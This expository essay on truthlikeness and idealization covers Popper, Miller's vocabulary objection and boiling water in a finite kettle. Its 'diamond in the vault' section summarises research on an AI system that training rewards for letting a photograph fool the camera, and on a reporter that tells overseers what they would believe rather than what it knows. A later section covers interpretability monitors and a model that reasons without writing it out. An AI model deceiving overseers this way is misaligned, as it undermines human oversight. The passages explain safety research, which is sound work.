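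The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses planets to argue that Popper's rule is wrong. Suppose someone says that there are between 10 and 20 planets, then narrows this to exactly 20. The claim is now more informative but further from the truth. Adding "or eight" makes both claims true. It would be odd if narrowing the range, which made the false claim worse, made the true one better. Measuring closeness to the truth by average error supports this objection only up to a point. Removing numbers from the bottom of the range raises the true claim's average error from 6.4 to 8.4, at "eight, or from 17 to 20". Removing more lowers it to 6.0, at "eight or 20", because the right answer is then one of only two.

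Niiniluoto's later measure, known as min-sum, saves Popper's rule. It combines the error of the best state that a claim allows with the total error of all the states it allows. Kuipers (2023), in *A coherent trio of, distance and size based, measures*, gives the formula. For the weather, with equal weights, it becomes

distance = ½ × (fewest errors ÷ 3) + ½ × (total errors ÷ 12),

where 3 is the most errors a state can have and 12 is the total for all eight states. A true claim always has a best state with no errors, so only the total counts, and ruling out any wrong state reduces it. "Hot or dry" now scores 0.38 and beats "hot, dry or windy", with 0.42. The false report "hot, rainy and still" still beats the true "hot or rainy", by 0.21 to 0.29.

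Min-sum also gives odd results. "Cold" scores 0.5, the same as "any weather at all", although a traveller who believes "cold" will pack the wrong clothes and one who has heard nothing might pack for both heat and cold. The weights can also change the ranking. The encyclopedia adds the raw numbers of errors without dividing by 3 and 12, which puts "cold, dry and still" closer to the truth than "cold and dry", although it only adds another mistake. The formula above reverses that order. Kuipers objects that the two halves of the sum are different kinds of quantity, and calls the construction "ingenious but also somewhat ad hoc".

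Kuipers's own three measures divide a claim's similarity to the truth by the number of states it allows, which strongly favours precise claims. On all three, "cold, dry and windy" scores 0.33 despite being wrong about two features out of three, while the true claim "hot" scores at most 0.25 because it allows four states. The measures therefore rank the false report as closer to the truth than the true one, and few people who asked about the weather would agree.

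### How far is nine from eight?

All these measures need a distance between one complete answer and another. Counting errors is enough for three features, but numerical answers are harder to compare. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, collects cases that support different measures. If there are eight planets, "seven" and "nine" seem equally good, which suggests measuring by the difference. If Bob has received eight dollars, "four" and "sixteen" may seem equally bad because one is half the right figure and the other is double, even though "sixteen" is off by twice as much.

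For such cases, Kuipers has proposed a distance equal to one minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. By this measure, "four" and "sixteen" are equally far from the true number, eight, at 0.5. But "seven" is slightly farther from it than "nine", at 0.125 against 0.111.

Background knowledge can undermine either rule. Suppose a house contains 45 two-legged people, and so 90 legs. "Ninety-one" is only one off, but Mărginean thinks "ninety-four" is closer to the truth, because two-legged people can't have an odd number of legs between them. In another example, the correct answer is 1918, the year of the event Romania celebrates on its national day. Mărginean prefers the guess 1859, the year of an earlier union of Romanian lands, to 1929, when nothing comparable happened. One could reply that 1859 shows a better knowledge of history without being closer to 1918. Either way, someone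 who grades answers by distance has to decide what the question was meant to find out, and Mărginean concludes that no single formula fits all cases.

### Estimating closeness without knowing the truth

A person who knows the truth can calculate how close any simplified answer comes to it, once a measure is chosen. A person who doesn't know it can only estimate. Niiniluoto's method for this is to work out how close the claim would be to the truth in each possible state, multiply by the probability of that state, and add up the results:

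expected truthlikeness of A = sum over all states of (truthlikeness of A in that state × probability of that state on the evidence).

Suppose a forecaster thinks tomorrow has a 90 per cent chance of being hot, an 80 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance of wind, each independent of the others. Under the averaging measure, the expected number of errors is the sum of the chances that the forecast is wrong about each feature it mentions, plus half an error for each feature it leaves open.

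| Forecast | Chance that it is true | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | 43% | 0.7 |
| Hot and rainy | 72% | 0.8 |
| Hot | 90% | 1.1 |
| Any weather at all | 100% | 1.5 |

The forecast that is most likely to contain a mistake also has the fewest expected errors, so expected truthlikeness can justify a detailed answer that is probably false somewhere. But by the same measure, a forecaster should flatly state anything even slightly more likely than not, because a 51 per cent chance of wind makes "windy" marginally better than silence. People probably would not want a doctor or an engineer to follow that rule.

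The remedy is to count a false statement more heavily than a true one. Cevolani and Festa include such a weight in the general form of their measure, though they set it to one in their examples. If an error subtracts twice as much as a correct statement adds, mentioning a feature raises the expected score only when its chance of being right is above two thirds. The forecaster would then say "hot and rainy" and leave out the wind. How much more an error should count depends on what the listener will do with the answer.

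The forecaster could instead pass on the probabilities. People often grade such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). A lower score is better, but near misses don't improve it. In Mărginean's example, Bob is 30, and two people each give that age a probability of 0.4. One puts most of the remaining probability on 29 and 31, and the other puts most of it on 28 and 32. Both score 0.46, although the first was closer.

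Oddie argued in 2019 that no acceptable score for probabilities can also reward closeness to the truth. For Oddie, an acceptable score must, among other things, let forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. According to abstracts on PhilArchive, Miriam Schoenfield (2022) found scores that meet this condition and still reward closeness, in a certain sense, for some sets of possibilities, and Randall McCutcheon (2023) proved that one exists for every set. Mărginean keeps the Brier score but gives different mistakes different weights. These weights penalize a firm belief in one near miss as much as a belief split evenly between two, although Mărginean wanted the firm belief to do better. Nobody can set the weights until the truth is known, so the method can only judge an answer afterwards, too late to help someone decide whether to rely on it.

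Expected truthlikeness can be calculated beforehand, but it is only as good as the probabilities used. An asker who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather and gives all eight states the same probability gets 1.5 expected errors for every possible forecast, including the correct one. The calculation therefore can't help them decide which of two forecasters to believe. An asker who trusts the forecaster's probabilities can reproduce the whole table, but the result then depends mostly on that trust.

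The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by which expected truthlikeness gets closer to actual truthlikeness as observations accumulate, provided that every kind of thing that exists eventually turns up among them. Philosophers have worked this out in detail only for very simple languages, which can describe what kinds of things exist but not how they are related. Andrea Roselli (2020) objects that expected truthlikeness has no real connection to actual truthlikeness and so cannot show that science is approaching the truth. That seems too strong where the result applies, but it doesn't apply to someone who has only one question and one answer.

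Even a true answer can take such an asker further from the truth. The encyclopedia imagines someone who believes that there are either 7 planets or 100. An expert correctly tells this person that there are more than 7. The person now believes that there are 100, so the average error rises from 46.5 planets to 92. The expert could not have foreseen this without knowing what the person already believed.

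## The same weather in other words: how rankings of closeness can reverse

The previous section ranked weather reports mostly by counting errors about heat, rain and wind. David Miller, who helped refute Popper's definition of truthlikeness, objected in 1974 that this count depends on the choice of those three words. If we describe the same weather in other words, a report that was nearly right can become the worst possible.

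### Minnesotan and Arizonan weather

Suppose again that the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Miller kept the word "hot" and invented two others. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, which covers hot, rainy weather and cold, dry weather. It is "Arizonan" if it is hot if and only if it is windy. These words can describe all eight kinds of weather, and Eyre's *Corroboration and uncertainty* (2024) lists them in both vocabularies:

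| Report | Errors | The same report in Miller's words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy | 0 | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Hot, rainy, still | 1 | Hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 1 |
| Hot, dry, windy | 1 | Hot, not Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |
| Hot, dry, still | 2 | Hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, rainy, still | 2 | Cold, not Minnesotan, Arizonan | 2 |
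| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

"Cold, rainy and windy" goes from one error to three, because a wrong temperature now makes the other two features wrong as well. "Cold, dry and still" goes from three errors to one. It is wrong about both heat and rain, so it is right about whether they match, and the same is true of heat and wind.

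Changing the vocabulary also affects vaguer reports. In ordinary words, the true report "rainy" averages 1.0 errors over the states it allows, and the false report "dry" averages 2.0. In Miller's words both average 1.5, the same as the report "any weather at all".

The "if and only if" in the definition of "Minnesotan" doesn't show that the word is artificial, because someone who grew up with Miller's words could define "rainy" in the same way, as "hot if and only if Minnesotan". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that logic alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary. It adds that the methods that count only relevant consequences have the same problem, since the choice of words decides which statements are basic. Popper's own definition avoids the problem only because it never ranks one false claim above another.

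### Two speeds and two energies

Miller (1975), in *The accuracy of predictions*, extended the argument to measured quantities. Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, gives an example with numbers. Suppose Anna and Ben each predict the speeds of two objects, u and v. From these one can calculate two further quantities, a and b:

| | u | v | a = v − 2u | b = 2v − 3u |
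|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Anna | 0.15 | 1.225 | 0.925 | 2 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Ben is closer to the truth on both speeds and exactly right about v, but Anna is closer on both a and b and exactly right about b. The two vocabularies are again symmetrical, because u = b − 2a and v = 2b − 3a.

This kind of translation can't reverse every ranking. If Ben had missed both speeds in the same direction as Anna but by half as much, he would also have missed a and b by half as much. No other way of adding and subtracting multiples of the speeds would have put Anna ahead.

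M-Phi (2014), a blog on mathematical philosophy, uses kinetic energy to show why this matters for science. The classical formula for a particle of mass m and speed v is ½mv². Einstein's theory adds ⅜mv⁴/c², where c is the speed of light, followed by a series of smaller terms. A formula that keeps only the first added term is still false, but physicists would call it more accurate than the classical one. The classical formula is 0.75 per cent too low at a tenth of the speed of light and 3 per cent too low at a fifth. The longer formula is only 0.006 and 0.1 per cent too low at the same speeds.

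Subtracting 16.4 or 16.5 times the energy at the lower speed from the energy at the higher speed gives two new quantities. The classical formula comes closer than the longer formula to the true value of both, and about 28 times closer for the first. Anyone who knows these two quantities can work out both energies, so they describe the particle as completely as the energies do.

### Whether nature prefers some words

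No physicist has a use for those two quantities. A natural reply to Miller is that only some words describe real features of the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Armstrong held that it is up to developed science to find out which features are real.

The encyclopedia describes a difficulty for people who don't yet know the full truth. Suppose they have learned only that it is raining. In ordinary words, "cold, rainy and windy" must contain one error fewer than "cold, dry and windy", whatever the rest of the weather is. In Miller's words it can contain more. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, it contains three errors and "cold, dry and windy" contains two. Evidence about causes might help these people choose a vocabulary. For example, rain wets the ground at any temperature, but weather has no obvious effect just from being Minnesotan.

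Science doesn't always settle on a single vocabulary, however. Physicists can describe a moving ball by its mass and velocity or by its mass and momentum, which is mass times velocity, and neither vocabulary is artificial. Suppose a 2 kg ball moves at 10 m/s. Anna predicts 2.2 kg and 9 m/s, each off by 10 per cent. Ben predicts 2.1 kg and 10.5 m/s, each off by 5 per cent. If we add up the percentage errors for mass and velocity, Ben is closer, with a total of 10 to Anna's 20. But Anna's figures give a momentum only 1 per cent too low, while Ben's give one about 10 per cent too high. Anna is therefore closer on mass and momentum, with a total of 11 to Ben's 15.

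Fitelson doubts that the reply works for degrees of belief. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 1/2 and no rain a probability of 1/4, which don't add up to one. Probabilities of 5/8 and 3/8 get a better Brier score whether or not it rains. But Fitelson constructs two other quantities, interchangeable with the original pair, on which the faulty probabilities score better in both cases. The usual way of scoring beliefs treats "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, which Fitelson already finds a little artificial, because truth values don't seem to be numerical in the way that speeds are. The appeal to nature is therefore more convincing for weather and speeds than for probabilities.

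### Errors that come together

In *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, Eyre (2023) argues that the reversal comes from ignoring uncertainty. Measurements and predictions always have some uncertainty, and translating a number into another vocabulary changes its uncertainty too.

In the example of the two speeds, suppose that errors in u and v are independent and equally large on average. Errors in a and b then nearly always occur together, with a correlation of 0.99, so Anna's result, which is wrong about a and exactly right about b, is much more surprising than it looks. Adjusted for the correlation, her total squared error is 0.073 in both vocabularies, and Ben's is 0.010.

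Eyre treats the weather the same way. He scores each feature as 1 or −1, so that "Minnesotan" becomes heat multiplied by rain, and calculates a penalty for each report. "Cold, rainy and windy" gets a penalty of 4 in either vocabulary, and "cold, dry and still" gets 12. The first report still has three errors in Miller's vocabulary, but they all come from getting the temperature wrong.

This restores the original ranking only if errors about heat, rain and wind are independent. Eyre acknowledges that if errors about "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" were independent instead, Miller's ranking would be correct. People can investigate which assumption holds. A broken thermometer, for instance, doesn't make a rain gauge misread. The method is harder to apply to a deliberate simplification, because the speaker chooses the error, so it has no natural probability distribution.

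### Distances between states of the world

Pavel Tichý, who devised the weather example, replied in 1978 that Miller's sentences don't mean the same as the originals. In his view, a possible state of the world's distances from other possible states are part of what makes it that state. In ordinary words, "hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" differ in one feature, but their supposed translations differ in all three, so at least one of the translations must be wrong. The ranking therefore doesn't reverse, because the two error counts concern different things.

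The dispute continued for decades. In *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated*, Raclavský answers Miller's 2008 reply and accuses critics of ignoring distinctions about meaning on which the whole argument depends.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an awkward consequence of Tichý's reply. In its example, two teams of forecasters have the same evidence. One predicts "cold, rainy and windy" and is close to the truth. The other uses Miller's words, predicts "cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan", and is as far from the truth as possible. It is hard to believe that their predictions differ, since the same readings from a thermometer, a rain gauge and a wind meter would prove both teams right or wrong. The encyclopedia concludes that a defender of truthlikeness would still have to say that some vocabularies are better than others.

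### What the asker wants to know

In practice, the question someone asks often determines which terms to use when counting errors. A traveller who asks whether to pack warm clothes and an umbrella wants to know about heat and rain, and has no reason to count errors about whether the weather is Minnesotan.

For other questions, a feature like "Minnesotan" is the natural one to use. Suppose a staircase has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and the lamp is on exactly when both switches are in the same position. Both are up. The report "both down" is wrong about both switches but correctly implies that the lamp is on. The report "top up, bottom down" is wrong about only one switch but implies that the lamp is off. The second report is more useful to an electrician checking the switches, but less useful to somebody about to walk downstairs.

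A question like "What is the weather like?" doesn't specify which terms the answer should use. Whoever answers has to guess what the listener cares about, which suggests that closeness to the truth is always relative to somebody's interests. Miller drew a stronger conclusion, that no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. The staircase example suggests that this is too strong, because once someone has said that only the light matters, no change of words makes "top up, bottom down" the better report.

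Making closeness to the truth relative to interests is a serious problem for philosophers who want to say that science as a whole is getting closer to the truth. It matters less for a simplified answer, because the speaker can say which features the answer gets right. But that requires a word for each feature, and the listener may not have a word for a feature that would matter to them.

### The diamond in the vault

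In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to tell people what it has worked out internally. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains the report's main example, in which a system far more capable than people guards a diamond in a vault.

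The trainers run millions of simulated burglaries and reward the system whenever they can see the diamond at the end. The system gradually develops traps that nobody designed or understands. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the camera, the trainers see a diamond and reward the system, so training encourages it to let this happen.

To find out whether the diamond is really there, the trainers could add a "reporter", a second output that draws on the same internal state and answers questions. They would train it on cases where they believe they know the answer. The report describes two kinds of reporter that might result. A direct translator puts the system's own conclusions into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe and answers with that. Both reporters give the same answers in training if the trainers label every case correctly,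 but if the trainers make a mistake, the simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

One proposal is to favour the simpler reporter, which should be the direct translator because it only has to look up where the diamond is, while a simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning. This may fail if the system's concepts differ from ours. The report gives the example of a system that represents the vault atom by atom, so that a translator would have to consult the entry for every atom in the diamond, which could be more complicated than simulating a person. The report says this example "isn't particularly realistic", but argues that other mismatches between concepts could also make translation complicated.

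Another proposal is to change how the system represents the world, for instance by replacing its atoms with quantum fields, and see whether the reporter still works. A direct translator should fail, while a simulator could keep working. The report considers a dozen or so proposals and finds none entirely satisfactory by its strict standard, which requires a method to work even in the worst imaginable case.

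Applying Miller's argument here is an inference, but his example suggests a problem even for an honest translator. Suppose a forecasting system stores its conclusions as "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan", and its trainers accept a reporter that gets at most one of the three wrong. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, "cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan" meets that standard. In ordinary words it means "cold, dry and still", which is wrong about everything the traveller asked.

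Miller's vocabularies translate into each other exactly, by a short definition, whereas nobody knows how to translate the vault system's state. An exact and complete translation of that state would also remove Miller's problem, because a wholly correct report has no errors in any vocabulary. Miller's problem returns when the answer has to be simpler than what the system has worked out.

### Reading a model's internal state in 2026

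Researchers at the AI company Anthropic can now put part of a language model's internal state into English. The state at each point in a text is a long list of numbers, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a written description, and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They scored the result by

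score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean).

Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have proved useful. When an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which questions had been translated into English but their answers had been left in the original language. In another test, the researchers edited a description of the model's plan for a poem, replacing a rabbit with a mouse, and used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's internal state. The poem changed accordingly about half the time, which suggests that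 the descriptions capture something the model uses.

The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might include a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the theme right. The researchers cannot directly check what a description implies about a model's beliefs, because nobody can observe those beliefs, so they check whether the descriptions change as expected, for example by mentioning tests more often when the model is being tested.

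Miller's argument suggests a further reason for caution, though this too is an inference. The score measures distance in the model's numbers, and rescaling some of them could change which description scores best. A description could also reconstruct most of the activation and still be wrong about the one thing someone wanted to know.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team had moved from trying to understand models' mechanisms completely to work that could help with safety within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text are now the basis of monitors the company uses in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The work has become more urgent because people can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving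 problems without writing out its reasoning.

Cammarata is more hopeful, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most of the individual units, or neurons, in even very large models. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model, but after ordinary improvements to the design, Cammarata finds 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. If this working hypothesis is right, machine concepts may be closer to ours than they are in the vault example. But understanding each neuron separately may not be enough to answer a question. For example, someone who found a neuron for "Minnesotan" would still need to know the temperature to tell whether it was raining.

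## A falling ball and boiling water: can the false assumption be taken out again?

The measures of closeness in the last two sections compare an answer with the full truth, which scientists seldom have. Scientists can more often compare a simplified description with a less simplified one, by replacing a false assumption with a better one and seeing what changes. Philosophers call this de-idealization. For a falling ball it takes a few lines of algebra, but some philosophers think nobody can do it for boiling water.

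### Putting the air back

The simple law for a falling ball, v = gt, ignores the air. Suppose that the ball has a mass of 1 kg and that the air holds it back with a force proportional to its speed. Then

dv/dt = g − kv,

where v is the speed, t is the time since release, g is gravitational acceleration and k measures the drag. The ball speeds up towards a top speed of g/k, at which drag would balance gravity. The gap between its speed and this top speed shrinks at a rate proportional to the gap itself, so it decays exponentially, from g/k at the start to (g/k)e^(−kt) at time t. Subtracting the gap from the top speed gives

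v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

The simple law is the first term of this series. With g = 9.8 and k = 0.1, the top speed is 98 metres a second, and the two formulas compare as follows:

| Time | Speed without air (m/s) | Speed with drag (m/s) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 9.8 | 9.3 | 5% |
| 2 s | 19.6 | 17.8 | 10% |
| 5 s | 49 | 38.6 | 27% |
| 10 s | 98 | 61.9 | 58% |
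| 20 s | 196 | 84.7 | 131% |

Early in the fall, the error as a fraction of the true speed is about kt/2. Someone can therefore use v = gt for about a second if they accept an error of 5 per cent, or about a fifth of a second if they accept only 1 per cent. If a thicker medium made k ten times larger, both times would be ten times shorter. These limits are the law's range of validity, and nobody could work them out from v = gt alone because it does not contain k.

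The limits are only as reliable as the formula with drag, which is also idealized. For a ball falling through air, drag is roughly proportional to the square of the speed. If we use that rule and keep the same top speed, the simple law stays within 5 per cent for nearly four seconds instead of one, and after ten seconds it is 31 per cent too high instead of 58.

A partial correction can also make things worse. Keeping the first two terms of the series reduces the error after one second from 5 per cent to 0.2 per cent. But after 20 seconds the two terms cancel, which would mean the ball had stopped in mid-air, and after that their sum would mean it was rising.

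### A description or a second ball

As with the skydiver earlier, v = gt is approximately true of the real ball and exactly true of a stand-in, a ball in a vacuum. Anyone can turn a stand-in into an approximation by dropping the imaginary ball and keeping the equation, but Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, points out that an approximation can't always be turned into a stand-in. Biologists often describe the growth of a bacterial colony with an exponential law. If the colony starts with one bacterium and doubles every hour, the law gives 1.41 bacteria after half an hour, which is impossible. The approximation improves as the colony grows, and with millions of bacteria the fractions no longer matter. But even an imaginary infinite colony can't serve as the stand-in, because for it the law reduces to "infinity equals infinity" and no longer describes how the colony grows.

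### Galilean idealization

In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin gave the name "Galilean idealization" to the practice of simplifying a problem to make it manageable and adding the complications back later. *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi, 2022) quotes McMullin's account of Galileo's insight that people can understand a complex situation only by taking its causes separately and then combining them. A scientist can separate the causes on paper, by leaving drag out of the equation, or in a laboratory, by pumping the air out of a tube before dropping the ball.

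McMullin also thought that successful corrections are evidence that the original model was roughly true. He argued that if a model fitted the observations without resembling the thing itself, we would have no reason to expect a correction based on that resemblance to produce a correct prediction (quoted in Saatsi, 2015, *Models, Idealisations, and Realism*). For example, adding drag to the forces on the falling ball leads to the prediction of a top speed, and skydivers do reach one. A curve fitted only to the first second of many falls would not indicate a top speed.

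Saatsi adds that a realist should explain why the false assumption did no harm, and suggests doing so by showing that the prediction would have succeeded even if the assumption had been different. In the first tenth of a second of the fall, for instance, any value of k between 0 and 0.1 gives the same speed to within half a per cent, so the simple law's wrong value hardly matters.

Not every simplification is a promise to add something back later. In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg complained that thirty years of work had produced little agreement about what idealization is, and he divided it into three kinds:

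- In Galilean idealization, scientists simplify to make a problem solvable and intend to remove the distortions as their methods improve.
- In minimalist idealization, they keep only the main causes of what they want to explain, and adding detail would not improve the explanation.
- In multiple-models idealization, they keep several models with conflicting assumptions and do not expect to merge them, as when forecasters run different models of the same weather.

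The same false assumption can be a different kind of idealization depending on why it is made. A student who ignores air resistance because the full equation is too hard is making a Galilean idealization. A teacher who ignores it to explain why a heavy ball and a light one fall almost together is making a minimalist idealization, because air resistance would only distract from the explanation.

Philosophers also disagree about how minimalist idealization works. *Deidealization* (Knuuttila and Morgan 2019) contrasts two views. Michael Strevens holds that setting a factor to zero or infinity marks it as making no difference, and that the explanation comes from the factors that do make a difference. Robert Batterman thinks the idealization itself can be part of the explanation, because it shows which details are irrelevant. He has developed this view mainly for cases that involve infinity.

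### Boiling in a finite kettle

In *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues quote the physicist Leo Kadanoff's claim that "the existence of a phase transition requires an infinite system". Boiling is a phase transition, and a kettle contains a finite number of molecules, so the claim seems to imply that water in a kettle cannot boil.

Kadanoff's claim depends on a mathematical definition. In statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of matter in terms of its molecules, physicists calculate the properties of water from a sum with one smooth term for each state the molecules can be in. For finitely many molecules the result is also smooth, so the density can change very steeply with temperature but can't jump. Physicists get a true jump by letting the number of molecules and the volume grow without end while keeping their ratio fixed. They call this the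 thermodynamic limit.

For a real kettle the difference is tiny. A rough estimate of the range of temperatures over which the change happens is

width ≈ k_B T² ÷ L,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature, and L is the heat needed to boil all the water. For a kilogram of water this is about 10⁻²⁴ of a degree. By comparison, water in Denver boils at about 95 °C because the air pressure is lower there. Someone who says that water boils at exactly 100 °C is therefore wrong by an undetectable amount for assuming a perfectly sharp change, and by five degrees for leaving out the altitude.

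Batterman's argument mainly concerns the critical point, where the difference between liquid and vapour disappears. As pressure rises, the vapour above boiling water becomes denser, and water reaches its critical point at about 374 °C and 218 times normal air pressure. Close to their critical points, fluids as different as xenon and carbon dioxide follow the same mathematical laws. Batterman (2004) argues in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops* that the infinite limit is not regular at such points, roughly meaning that what happens at the limit differs in kind from what happens on the way to it. Batterman concludes that the large-scale theory of heat does not reduce to statistical mechanics at these points.

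Batterman makes a similar claim about drops of liquid breaking apart in *Idealization and modeling* (2008). Physicists who treat the liquid as continuous can explain features of the break that, in his view, no one could fully understand from a completely detailed description of the molecules. The claim about critical points is attractive for the same reason. Even a perfect list of what every molecule in one container of xenon is doing would not explain why carbon dioxide behaves the same way.

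### Norton and Butterfield reply

Norton answers that a jump requires only the limit of a formula, and not a system with infinitely many parts. He illustrates this with the function

f(x) = (x ÷ L)²ⁿ,

where L is now a fixed length and n is a whole number. For every finite n the function is smooth. With n = 10, it rises from 0.12 at x = 0.9L to 6.7 at x = 1.1L. With n = 100, it rises from less than a billionth to 190 million over the same distance. As n grows, the function approaches one that is zero below L and infinite above it. That limiting function has a jump, and it describes the functions with large n very well, although nobody has mentioned a system in which n is infinite.

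The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield calls this "emergence before the limit", according to Norton. Butterfield uses "emergence" to mean behaviour that is new and robust compared with that of the parts. He holds that a large but finite amount of water already has such behaviour, and that physicists can still derive it from the molecules. He therefore keeps the word "emergent" but rejects Batterman's conclusion that reduction fails. Norton finds the word less useful when it refers to perfect jumps, because nobody can observe one. An experiment that somehow established a perfect jump in boiling water would refute the theory that water consists of finitely many molecules.

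Norton's second argument is that an infinite stand-in may not resemble the finite things it replaces. He compares the ratio of surface area to volume in three shapes as they grow. The first is a capsule, a cylinder of radius 1 with rounded ends, which gets longer. The second is an expanding sphere. The third is an ellipsoid that starts as a sphere of radius 1 and stretches in only one direction.

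| Shape and what grows | Ratio at 1 | Ratio at 10 | Ratio at 100 | Limit of the ratios | Ratio of the infinite shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule, length of the cylinder | 2.57 | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2 | 2 |
| Sphere, radius | 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0 | no such shape |
| Ellipsoid, half its length | 3 | 2.37 | 2.36 | 3π/4 ≈ 2.36 | 2 |

The infinite cylinder is a good stand-in for a long capsule. An infinite sphere is impossible, because every point on it would have to be infinitely far from the centre, and there are no such points. The ellipsoid also turns into an infinite cylinder, but its ratio approaches 3π/4, while the cylinder's is 2. The ratios differ because the ellipsoid tapers along its whole length, however long it gets. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would give a result about 15 per cent too low, and making the ellipsoid longer would not remove the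 error.

Infinite systems in physics can cause worse problems. Norton shows that an endless chain of weights joined by springs, all at rest, can start moving and gain energy with no cause. Each weight moves because its neighbour pushes it, and since the chain never ends, there is always another neighbour to do the pushing. This cannot happen in a finite chain, because the last weight has no further neighbour. Physicists rule out such motions by adding conditions chosen to make the infinite system behave like a finite one.

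An infinite system used as a stand-in for finite ones adds nothing if it agrees with their limit, because someone has already calculated that limit. If it disagrees, it leads to wrong answers about real boiling water. Norton concludes that people can and should do without the infinite system.

He applies the same reasoning to the renormalization group, which physicists use to explain why different fluids behave alike near their critical points. In one version, they group neighbouring molecules into clusters, describe each cluster as a single unit, then repeat the process with the new units. If every cluster is two units wide in each direction, each step leaves an eighth as many units. As the steps continue, most of the details that distinguish one fluid from another disappear. Each step requires the old and new descriptions to give the same sum over states. For infinitely many molecules that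 sum is zero or infinite, so the equation would give no information. The method therefore works on finite systems, and the infinite one appears only as a point that completes the diagram.

In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, Strevens thinks Norton goes too far, and defends infinite models with an example from genetics. Suppose half of a population has a useful trait, and natural selection should raise its share to 60 per cent in the next generation. Chance also affects the share. If the next generation is like a random draw, the share will typically differ from 60 per cent by about 15 percentage points in a population of 10, but by only about 1.5 points in a population of 1,000. Biologists often want to leave chance out, but their models have no single number for it that they could set to zero, as one can set k to zero to remove drag, so they imagine an infinite population instead.

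Strevens admits that one cannot simply put infinity into the formula. Norton found this problem with the bacteria, since 60 per cent of an infinite population is as infinite as the other 40 per cent. But Strevens argues that biologists can still construct a genuine infinite model from the finite ones. According to Fletcher and colleagues, he holds that this model explains the outcome better than the detailed one. He does not take up Batterman's stronger claim that some infinities are essential.

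Norton and Butterfield have the better argument about the kettle itself. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) cites the philosopher John Earman's principle that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when one removes the idealizations. The perfect jump disappears in a finite kettle, but the extremely steep change remains, and that is all anyone has observed. Batterman could still reply that Norton takes the limit too, and that without it nobody would understand why xenon and carbon dioxide behave alike. Norton's argument lets physics do without an infinite kettle, but the explanation still uses the mathematics of infinity.

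### Do idealizations need checking?

Potochnik, who opposes veritism, holds that idealizations are rampant and unchecked. In a 2017 passage that Luo and Chua quote, Potochnik writes that some are permanent, because scientists do not aim to remove them for the sake of accuracy. Scientists also make little effort to show that everything they left out was unimportant. If a false assumption can itself help people understand something, as Potochnik believes, scientists may have no reason to remove it.

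Knuuttila and Morgan agree that scientists often make their models more realistic, but deny that this simply reverses the original simplification. Economists do not usually start with a full description of an economy and remove parts, so they have no full description to return to. Economists also leave out many small influences that could matter when taken together. Some assumptions are there to make the mathematics work, so the model might fail without them.

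One of their examples is "economic man", the perfectly rational consumer of economic theory. In 1921 Frank Knight gave him complete knowledge of the present and the future. Removing that assumption takes more than making him ignorant of some things, because Knight divided ignorance into risk, to which people can attach probabilities, and true uncertainty, to which they can't. Knight later added that his economic man was really a slot machine, with no intelligence at all. To make him realistic, an economist would have to give him a mind, which is much harder than changing k from 0 to 0.1.

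Knuuttila and Morgan sort such work into four kinds. Economists may have to rearrange a model's causes, rewrite its mathematics, make its abstract concepts concrete, or fit it to a particular place. Health economists, for example, made the vague idea of "utility" concrete by turning it into years of life adjusted for their quality. A model fitted to one place may not work in another. Some anti-poverty programmes succeeded in one location after researchers adapted the underlying model to it, but did less well elsewhere.

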